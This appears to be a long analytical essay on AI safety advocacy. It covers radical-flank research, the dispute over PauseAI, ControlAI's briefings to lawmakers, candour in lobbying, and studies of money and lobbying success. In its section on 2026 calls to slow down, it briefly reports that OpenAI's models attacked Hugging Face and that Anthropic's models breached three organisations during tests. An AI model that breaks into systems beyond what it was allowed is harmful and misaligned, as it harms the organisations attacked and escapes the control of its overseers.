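### Evidence on radical flanks

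The classic study of radical flanks, Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), examined the income of major US civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. It found that as parts of the movement became more radical, white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP, with no sign of the backlash that many people assumed had happened. Haines couldn't isolate what moved the donors, because the radicals differed from the moderates in both demands and tactics, and riots and landmark laws came in the same years. His result also concerns moderate groups' income, and more money doesn't necessarily get a group's bill passed.

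*Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits, 2017), which tested political positions without any protest, found that a fairly extreme position looks closer to the centre when people also see a more extreme one on the same side. This supports the contrast mechanism for demands, but people can still oppose a policy that looks more centrist to them.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of demands and tactics separately. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demand and tactics, and described the second, moderate group the same way to everyone.

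In the climate experiment, the first group's moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and its radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and its radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| The other group's approach | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
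|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 points in the second, both small gains of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support, and in the climate experiment they had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured about the moderate group.

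PauseAI's approach corresponds to a radical demand with moderate tactics. In both experiments, the moderate group did slightly better alongside a group with that combination than alongside one with a moderate demand, by 0.22 and about 1.8 points, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a peaceful group with a radical demand hurts its moderate allies, and only weak evidence that it helps them.

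Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because a group's actions are better evidence of its character than its mission statement. This may be true of the public, but the result could be different for lawmakers, because congressional aides read draft bills for a living and may notice differences between demands that an online participant would miss. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on lawmakers.

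The design also made a contrast effect more likely, because people read about the two groups one after the other and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. In the animal rights experiment, radicalism also reduced support for the radical group by between one and two points on the seven-point scale, several times what the moderates gained.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

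Studies of real protests are less controlled but more realistic. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, learned in advance that the climate group Just Stop Oil would block the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the protests, and 1,415 of them answered again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

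Each one-point rise in people's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in their support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points in their identification with it. Ostarek and colleagues later published the research in a journal as *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Like most of this literature, the study tested radical tactics rather than ambitious demands.

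The effect is small even if it is entirely causal. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the estimates use the survey's own scales, the protests would explain about 0.02 points of a 0.06-point rise in support. A likely explanation for the other two-thirds is COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which overlapped with the protests.

COP27 could also distort the central result. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference, and the conference might have made them warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with greater support for climate policies, whereas we'd expect it to be if general climate news were responsible. This is reasonable but not conclusive. Social Change Lab's founder also worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion,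 so an independent replication would be welcome.

Randomising people's exposure to protest news avoids this problem. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial in which 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, while 649 read none. Those who read an article attached more importance to the environment as an issue than those who didn't. This is some evidence that disruption draws attention to a cause, but again the trial didn't test the effect of demands.

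The best of these studies show that moderate organisations benefited from radicals, but not that moderate policies did. This gap matters to anyone who wants laws because legislators vote on bills, though a more popular Friends of the Earth may lobby for them better. In the M25 study, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could be due to chance. People who already disliked moderate climate groups seemed to turn against the policies, while sympathisers supported them more. Simpson's team found no drop in support for policies, but reported no rise either.

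### The argument over PauseAI

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, believes the organisation's main effect is to make moderate measures possible. She argues that licensing and testing seem less controversial when some people openly demand a halt. A call to pause also puts the burden on companies to prove their models are safe, rather than on critics to prove them dangerous.

She draws on her earlier work in animal advocacy. Some activists break into farms to film conditions, others run campaigns against meat companies, and others work with the same companies on alternatives to meat. In her experience, the radicals made it easier for the reasonable ones to get meetings. This is first-hand evidence, but it leaves out any meetings the radicals may have prevented, because activists can't observe those.

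Anton Leicht expects the opposite. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that a popular movement would damage both the experts who advise lawmakers and existing public support. Few people know the arguments about AI risk well, so protesters' actions will shape what everyone else thinks AI safety is. Opponents will use each misstep against the whole field, especially where protesters and policy groups share funders.

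Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly separate, but he doubts that it would in AI safety. Simpson's team similarly predicts that moderates who distance themselves from radicals should benefit more, and that opponents could reverse the effect if they succeed in linking the two. There is some support for Leicht's doubt, since ARI and ControlAI publicly endorsed the same Kill Switch Act and an outsider could easily take them for one campaign.

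An incident in late 2025 shows the danger he has in mind. Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by someone said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI had to issue a statement even though it bans lawbreaking and had nothing to do with the threat.

Leicht also worries that organised activism makes real public concern look fake. He thinks the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because senators believed grassroots opposition to it was genuine. If AI safety donors had visibly built that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it. He says senior officials already watch where AI safety money goes and discount advice they can trace to the main funders. This argument is stronger against paid mobilisation than against volunteers who write to their own representatives.

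His other objections are about whether a movement would stay useful:

- The right policy keeps changing as the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand.
- Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, so members have no way to tell whether their movement is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can at least count deaths.
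- People who join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies may take the movement over.

The first objection seems too strong. The demand to "pause until it is safe" doesn't depend on a particular model or computing threshold, and Elmore thinks the public should say what laws should achieve while experts write the details. PauseAI US has also campaigned for a federal testing programme, so it can evidently ask for something new without breaking up.

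The risk of newcomers taking over a campaign is harder to dismiss. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its solutions. That keeps the demand fixed, but enough newcomers can vote to change it, or can leave. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance with wider anti-AI groups to fill with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gives data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, however, thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects.

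Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking credibly for one constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that backed laws against sexual abuse imagery. These groups would be harder to capture and would embarrass each other less. They would also lose any benefit from the contrast effect, since none of them would ask for anything close to a halt.

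PauseAI's small size limits both the harm Leicht fears and the help Elmore hopes for. Leicht says that its part in defeating the 2025 moratorium "paled dramatically" beside the campaign led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

### Whether protests work at all

In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) gave the most weight to studies that use rain as a natural experiment. Rain keeps protesters at home but is unrelated to local opinion, so researchers can compare otherwise similar places where it did and didn't rain. He concluded that peaceful protests very probably work in some settings, but wasn't sure how far this applies elsewhere.

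Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Do Political Protests Matter?* to study April 2009 rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Places with dry weather had larger rallies and voted more Republican in the 2010 elections. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. Disruption that turned violent therefore seems to have lost votes for the movement, whatever its effect on donations to moderate groups.

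These were mass movements. A protest of 300 people can't swing an election through turnout, so PauseAI has to rely on press coverage and on members contacting their representatives. Dickens's conclusion suggests that a much larger PauseAI could matter, but it is only weak evidence that PauseAI matters at its current size.

### Which harms make people act

PauseAI would find it easier to grow if its central message, the risk of extinction, moved people more. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised, preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 on an index of mobilisation, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships.

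The index seems to be relative, with the most effective harm set at 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The trial did measure some real behaviour, and more than a quarter of all participants signed a petition for AI regulation. The organisation had planned separate British and American experiments with about 1,600 people each, according to its funding proposal (Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*), but the published results cover only Britain, and Americans might respond differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a separate test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about existential risk also did worst.

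These trials compared reasons for acting, not policies. An advocate could ask for a halt to protect jobs, or for a transparency law to prevent extinction. The results are still awkward for PauseAI, since extinction is the main reason to want a global halt and water use seems a weak one. If PauseAI recruits people through their worries about data centres, it faces the problem of capture that Leicht describes.

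A radical flank doesn't need to be popular to help. Just Stop Oil was widely disliked, but the M25 study still found a small positive effect. However, about 92% of respondents had heard of the group after the protests, and few AI groups can be nearly that well known. A message that persuades few members of the public can also still persuade a small, powerful audience, which is why ControlAI takes its warnings about extinction directly to lawmakers.

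Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to distract people from smaller harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias or misinformation. Moderates therefore have one less reason to want radicals to keep quiet.

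### The calls to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI didn't sign FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Musk also endorsed the essay, but he had signed the 2023 letter, so his endorsement doesn't show a change of position. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, adopted the same language.

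On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Under Elmore's theory, these events look like success. After radicals had spent three years saying that AI development should slow down, the heads of two leading companies said something similar, and audits became the moderate option that even the president could sign.

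The obvious rival explanation is the summer's break-ins, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic reason to slow down without any prompting from PauseAI. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

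The timing suggests that the break-ins were the more likely trigger. Calls for a pause had been public since March 2023 without persuading either chief executive, but both men changed their language within about two months of the Hugging Face attack. If ambitious advocacy alone had been enough, we would expect some change before then.

There was a little movement before the attack. In June, a month earlier, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing frontier development, in an essay about how much of its own research Claude was doing. That was too early for the break-ins to explain, but rapid progress in AI could explain it, so it isn't clear evidence of the activists' influence either.

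Radical advocacy may still have had a more limited effect. Perhaps the break-ins created a demand for action, and earlier advocacy determined which actions people thought of. The record, including executives' calls to slow down after an accident, fits this account, but it fits equally well with the idea that anyone would suggest slowing down after losing control of a machine.

The terms the companies and the president agreed to are more informative. The accord's provision for external auditors resembles the audits in Illinois and in Brundage's proposals, and nothing in the accord resembles a halt. Moderate advocates had supplied the substance. If the radicals contributed, they did so by making that substance look moderate, which is how a positive flank effect should work, though again nobody measured it.

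It is also unclear whether the moderates gained much. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and bipartisan Senate talks on binding rules stalled around the same time. A voluntary accord could also reduce support for a law, just as the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax in the experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein. And executives who say "pace" can decide for themselves what the word commits them to, a freedom that PauseAI's demand was meant to deny them.

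Since every member of Congress saw the same news that summer, a better test would compare members whose constituents had been contacting them about a pause before July with similar members who had heard from nobody, and see which of them backed the Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act. PauseAI groups form where people already worry about AI, so researchers would have to adjust for that, perhaps by matching districts on earlier polling. PauseAI US could help by publishing which offices its members contacted and when.

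## Whether advocates should tell lawmakers their full position

A group that lobbies for a transparency law may privately think the world should ban superintelligence, and it has to decide whether to tell lawmakers so. Three lobbyists can ask a senator for the same modest bill and be doing quite different things:

- One believes the bill is about right. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), for example, thought that good safety standards, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%.
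- Another wants something stronger, admits it, and asks for the bill as a step. PauseAI UK's name tells MPs what it wants, but *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* describes its campaign for a law holding AI companies liable for damage their models cause.
- Another wants something stronger and hides it, so the senator wrongly concludes that the bill is all the lobbyist thinks necessary.

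Advocates can campaign for a second-best policy without being dishonest, as long as they don't conceal which policy they prefer. As one reader told Leahy and Alfour, someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it's more likely to pass.

### The case for candour

Leahy and Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, kept meeting people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly supported something weaker, which they call lying. Their main example of a weaker position was support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. A lobbyist can mislead a senator without saying anything false, though most people would not call that lying.

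Leahy and Alfour also argue that each person's silence makes it harder for others to speak. If twenty experts privately favour a halt but each mentions only audits, a senator who consults them all will conclude that no serious person favours a halt. An expert who then asks for one will sound like a crank. Leahy and Alfour say that people often told them they were a minority within AI safety, and that Amodei had used scaling policies to portray a moratorium as extreme. How much of this was due to silence depends on how many people were hiding their views, and the essay relies on private conversations to show that. At least one person who replied to the essay preferred safety standards on their merits, given how little countries were coordinating.

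Nate Soares of MIRI thinks candour is also more persuasive. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so an adviser who mentions extinction apologetically teaches them to treat it as a fringe worry. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. But the official was already worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

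Soares had advised friends who helped draft SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. After Newsom vetoed the bill, one of them concluded that a slightly weaker version might have succeeded, but Soares drew the opposite lesson. He says it looks "fishy" for people who expect everyone to die to propose annual reporting. He argues that the message about extinction hadn't got through, citing Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry.

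This reading of SB 1047 is weak, because the bill's release ban and shutdown clause went well beyond annual reporting. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on it. The gap between the danger and the remedy is much wider in SB 53, which Newsom signed. Soares himself accepts that he and his friend could each interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

Soares's newer evidence comes from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the very blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. These responses surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But most of the celebrities they emailed didn't reply, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so publicly at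 the time he was writing, which limits how much their agreement helps a campaign that needs votes.

Advocates can be candid in the way Soares recommends and still make a modest ask. He suggests telling a senator plainly what you believe, offering to explain why, and working together in the meantime wherever your interests overlap. He objects to people who think superintelligence is the urgent danger but talk only about terrorists and bioweapons. One commenter agreed about speaking plainly but warned against acting as if the danger were obvious, because a listener who doesn't find it obvious may feel you think they're stupid.

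### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more concerned with how an ask affects the person making it. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he says he spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt cheap safeguards. They know the technology and their employers well, so they notice when he bluffs. He can admit uncertainty without losing his audience, he often learns from their objections, and he can see whether they do what he asked.

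He says advocates of radical change mostly address politicians and the public, who can't easily catch their mistakes and whose attention they have to grab. He thinks this makes many of these advocates careless. He bases this on activists he knows, and he warns that the argument isn't a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and says he might work on one himself.

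For a lobbyist, the argument depends more on how much the audience knows than on how moderate the ask is. Someone who asks a state senator to require incident reports is making a moderate ask, but the senator may know almost nothing about AI. Shlegeris replies that people who seek small changes in government get many of the same benefits, because officials understand how government works. That seems only half right, because a committee lawyer will catch a badly drafted clause but may not catch a false claim about what a model can do.

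Yudkowsky objected in the comments that moderates have also made serious mistakes. He pointed to work associated with Open Philanthropy in 2021 that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050, and argued that people who want to seem reasonable end up believing whatever their friends find comfortable. Another commenter replied that moderate strategies are different from moderate beliefs. In a small example of how a well-informed audience can catch mistakes, Shlegeris and another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of the reports he was attacking, and he accepted the correction.

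Another reply argued that careful reasoning doesn't depend on which policy someone supports. Someone could donate to PauseAI, take Anthropic's defenders seriously and care whether those defenders considered them well informed. They would keep some of the benefits Shlegeris describes while still asking for a halt. A PauseAI volunteer agreed, but said he struggled to get staff at AI companies into a real conversation. Moderates have the opposite problem, since they may grow too fond of the people they talk to, which Shlegeris accepts does happen.

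### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's campaign, whose American work Leahy now directs, is the main test of telling lawmakers directly that AI could cause extinction. Its staff email lawmakers they have never met, follow up persistently and offer a 45-minute briefing. García Martínez, who leads the British work, describes these briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Staff introduce the danger with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and show the lawmaker its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. They then explain why researchers can't fully understand or control these systems, ask the lawmaker for public support, and try to get an introduction to a colleague.

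The table gives the position in early May 2026, mostly from lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

| | Contact with lawmakers | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160 meetings, 125 public supporters | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment |
| Canada | About 100 lawmakers in nine months | International prohibition of superintelligence | Parliamentary hearings |
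| United States | 18 members of Congress and staff at over 90 offices in nine months | Global prohibition of superintelligence | No law; ControlAI later endorsed the Kill Switch Act |

García Martínez counts 126 British parliamentarians briefed in person by February. Adding the Canadians and the members of Congress brings the total to 244. That excludes meetings in Germany and any later ones in Britain, so the claim of over 250 lawmakers in four countries is plausible.

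The British request is milder than ControlAI's aim. The statement mentions extinction in its first sentence and says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for binding regulation that the government had already promised. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staff turned to the case for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue. The 125 signatures are therefore good evidence that politicians will publicly endorse an alarming description of the risk, but they don't show support for a ban. There is some evidence of such support in Canada, where ControlAI's statement does ask for a prohibition. Its supporters there include Conservative MPs, several senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's MPs.

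When ControlAI first showed the British statement to MPs and staffers, the MPs and staffers warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, and a group that took their advice would have dropped its central message for no reason. García Martínez now wants much more evidence before changing a message she cares about than before changing a detail. This has worked well for her, but it would also make a mistaken message hard to correct, which is the danger Shlegeris sees in activism.

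### How much of this is independent evidence?

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the assessment, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all this. Outsiders can check the names of the signatories, the record of the debates and the text of the amendment, but not how many lawmakers ignored the emails or how many signatories already agreed.

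In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. A year later, lgonza put the share of previously uncommitted politicians who signed after a meeting at 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 signatures, so more than 45 of the 125 supporters must have signed before a meeting or without one. An estimated five to ten signed because of emails from constituents. Others may have been persuaded by colleagues or already been worried.

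García Martínez says support grew faster once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because supporters began introducing colleagues. That fits 2025, when the total passed 100 in December. But growth then slowed to about five new names a month, from around eight a month over the previous year, and the total was 125 by early May. Staff may have moved on to debates and amendments, or the most receptive lawmakers may already have signed.

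She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. American politicians were growing anxious too, possibly for reasons unrelated to ControlAI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable that turned to existential questions, though members also worried about chatbots handling government data and AI-generated pornography. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That report does not connect his plan to ControlAI's briefings.

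### What a signature shows about a vote

A lawmaker who signs takes some risk of ridicule, so a signature is better evidence of support than a friendly meeting. García Martínez says parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so she judges them by whether they sign, make introductions or sponsor events. Asking for signatures also gives ControlAI a specific request whose results it can see, which Shlegeris thought radicals lacked.

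But the statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill. An MP could sign it and then vote for something like SB 53 without contradicting it, since that is binding regulation too. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

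The amendment goes further than the statement and would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it in March 2026. Even if all of them had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed by May. Others might vote for the amendment, but the Commons hadn't considered it by early May, so the campaign hadn't yet tested any signatory's support.

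lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, with roughly three people working on it. The ranking depends on counting peers and devolved legislators. Among MPs alone, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in a year. It had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's result may still be the more impressive one.

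A campaign that recruits MPs quickly may still fail to change the law. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has won the support of 192 MPs since 2020 without getting its bill passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign did get its law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, but only after 412 MPs had backed the idea and around 200,000 people had written to their MPs. The Big Ask had the support of about nine times as many MPs as ControlAI has.

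### What each approach puts at risk

If advocates ask only for a modest measure, a lawmaker may conclude that the problem is small. The carbon tax experiments suggest that advocates can reduce this risk by admitting how little the measure would achieve. This also gives the lawmaker an accurate idea of what the bill is for, which silence about the larger aim would not.

Hiding the aim is also risky because someone may find out. Many AI safety groups have published what they want, and Leicht says officials already trace where the field's money comes from. Suppose, using the earlier example, that concealment raises a modest bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. If the bill would reduce risk by 0.1 points, concealment reduces expected risk by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 points. If exposure would set the group back two years of useful lobbying, and each year would have reduced risk by 0.005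 points, concealment does more good than harm only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Exposure could also damage honest groups, since lawmakers may not tell them apart from the group that was exposed.

Openness also has drawbacks. Opponents of an audit bill can quote its sponsor's wish for a ban, and a senator who likes audits may worry that they will make a ban easier to enforce. The senator is entitled to consider that possibility, which is a reason for advocates to disclose that they want a ban even when doing so loses votes.

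An ambitious ask may end an advocate's access altogether. ControlAI's signatories have introduced it to colleagues, so it clearly isn't unwelcome in Parliament. But lgonza found only about one recorded ministerial meeting for ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and none with the technology department, although it did brief the Prime Minister's office. Its position may not be the reason, because all non-industry groups together had only 28 AI meetings with that department, fewer than Google and DeepMind had. A fair test would compare ControlAI with a moderate group of the same size and age.

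In the United States, ControlAI says it doesn't support policies that fail to address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. This keeps its message clear, but it can leave a sympathetic lawmaker with little to do, since no single legislator can arrange a global ban. One British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask García Martínez, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises practical next steps much earlier.

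## What research shows about money and lobbying success

Donations pay for an advocacy organisation's staff and their contacts, and the staff try to get meetings with lawmakers. In those meetings they give a lawmaker information or show that voters care about the issue. If this works, the lawmaker rewrites a clause, moves a bill up the queue or votes differently. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, defines lobbying as the transfer of information in private meetings. This definition excludes letter campaigns and advertising, which are meant to influence the same votes through public pressure.

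There are reasons to expect a large organisation to do better at every step, and reasons to doubt it:

| Step | Why size should help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contacts | A large group can hire several former officials | A contact loses value when the politician leaves |
| Access | Lawmakers already know its name | A small group can get meetings by asking |
| Information | It can keep the same experts for years | A lawmaker may need only one good expert |
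| Pressure | It has members in more districts | A few letters may be enough for a state legislator |
| A changed bill or vote | It can work on every committee at once | A large campaign alarms opponents |

### Paying for contacts and meetings

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates how much clients pay for a lobbyist's political connections. When a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as before, so the drop is a fair measure of what clients had been paying for the connection. The other 76% presumably paid for expertise and other contacts.

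The study measured what clients were willing to pay, and they could have been overpaying. But other research that *The Market for Political Influence* cites finds that politically connected firms have higher share prices and win more government contracts, so connections probably have some value. Relying on connections is also risky for a small organisation, because a group with one lobbyist can lose its best contact in a single election. A group with ten lobbyists will usually keep most of its contacts.

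In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donating helps people get meetings with officials. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with people who had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors.

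Random assignment makes this strong evidence that donations help people get meetings. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes. A charity can't make campaign donations, so its staff have to get meetings another way.

Simply asking lawmakers may be enough. García Martínez began ControlAI's British campaign by looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow. Emailing parliamentarians she didn't know took little effort and worked better than she expected, because many of them had few other sources of information about AI. Such emails may become less effective as more groups offer lawmakers briefings on AI.

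### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) tracked 98 issues for about four years each to find out how often lobbying was followed by a change in policy. The researchers picked organisations from federal lobbying records, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last issue they had worked on. This produced a mix of famous and obscure issues, including many that never came near a vote. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into "sides".

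Mostly, nothing happened. After two years policy hadn't changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still hadn't changed on 58. The richer side did little better than a coin toss:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Committee leaders and senior agency officials as allies | 56% |
| Recent former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Members | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
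| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| White House or party leaders as allies | 45% |

None of these figures differs reliably from 50%. One campaign in the study wanted to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The campaign had money from telephone companies, the support of nearly 100 groups and no organised opponents. The House passed its bill with two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal died in committee.

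Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Rich organisations often worked alongside poor ones, as the telephone companies did with consumer groups, and everyone on a side gets the same result, so comparing individual organisations will hide much of money's effect. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may already have what it wants. When one side spent heavily, the other usually did too, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where the side seeking change was much richer, and on 1 of the 7 where its opponents were much richer.

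The results look different when the researchers compare each side's resources with its opponents' and adjust for who in government was involved. A side seeking change has a 17% chance of getting at least some within two years if it is in the poorest fifth of sides relative to its opponents, and a 32% chance if it is in the richest fifth. For a side defending existing policy, the chance of success rises from 76% to 94%. These effects are large, but a description of *Lobbying and Policy Change* says that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Both can be true because so much else varies between issues. Richer sides seeking change no longer had an advantage after four years, although someone who expects dangerous AI by 2028 may care mainly about the first two.

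The president mattered more than money. When the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years was 6%, compared with 24% when it didn't. When the administration wanted change, defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy fell from 88% to 29%. These estimates come from only 18 and 12 issues, but the differences are large. Among outside groups' other assets, an ally with some control over the agenda, such as a committee chair, seemed the most useful. Much of lobbyists' work is helping officials who already agree with them, by counting votes or supplying arguments to persuade particular colleagues.

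Over the four years, policy changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on only 13. If modest change were much easier to win, we might expect the reverse. But the researchers classified outcomes rather than what advocates asked for, so we can't tell from these counts how many ambitious campaigns failed for each one that succeeded.

Sources disagree about whether the very largest organisations are a special case. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few entrenched groups do influence policy, while everyone else's spending cancels out. The 98 issues give this little support. Sides with more organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were no more likely to win, partly because these organisations opposed each other on 17 of the issues. A Cato Institute review of the book suggests that money lets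 a group take part in policy debates but doesn't secure victory, and notes that poor people's concerns barely reach the congressional agenda. An AI group that already takes part might therefore gain less from more money than it did from its first few hundred thousand dollars.

The ability to work on an issue for many years may be a better reason to want a large organisation. Lobbyists worked on 62 of the 98 issues both before and after the two years when the researchers first studied them. A proposal to fund hearing tests for babies took about a decade. Berry's earlier research found that liberal citizen groups succeeded partly by keeping experts on the same subject year after year, until officials and reporters knew whom to call. A small group can do this too, as long as its funding lasts.

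### How lobbying can pay well and change little

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. She tracked policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, appeared in an energy bill that failed and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Only five of the 445 bills passed, but 45 of the policies did. Someone who judged success by whether each bill passed would have missed most of the policies that became law. AI advocates' successes could be missed in the same way, because their provisions may end up in a defence bill.

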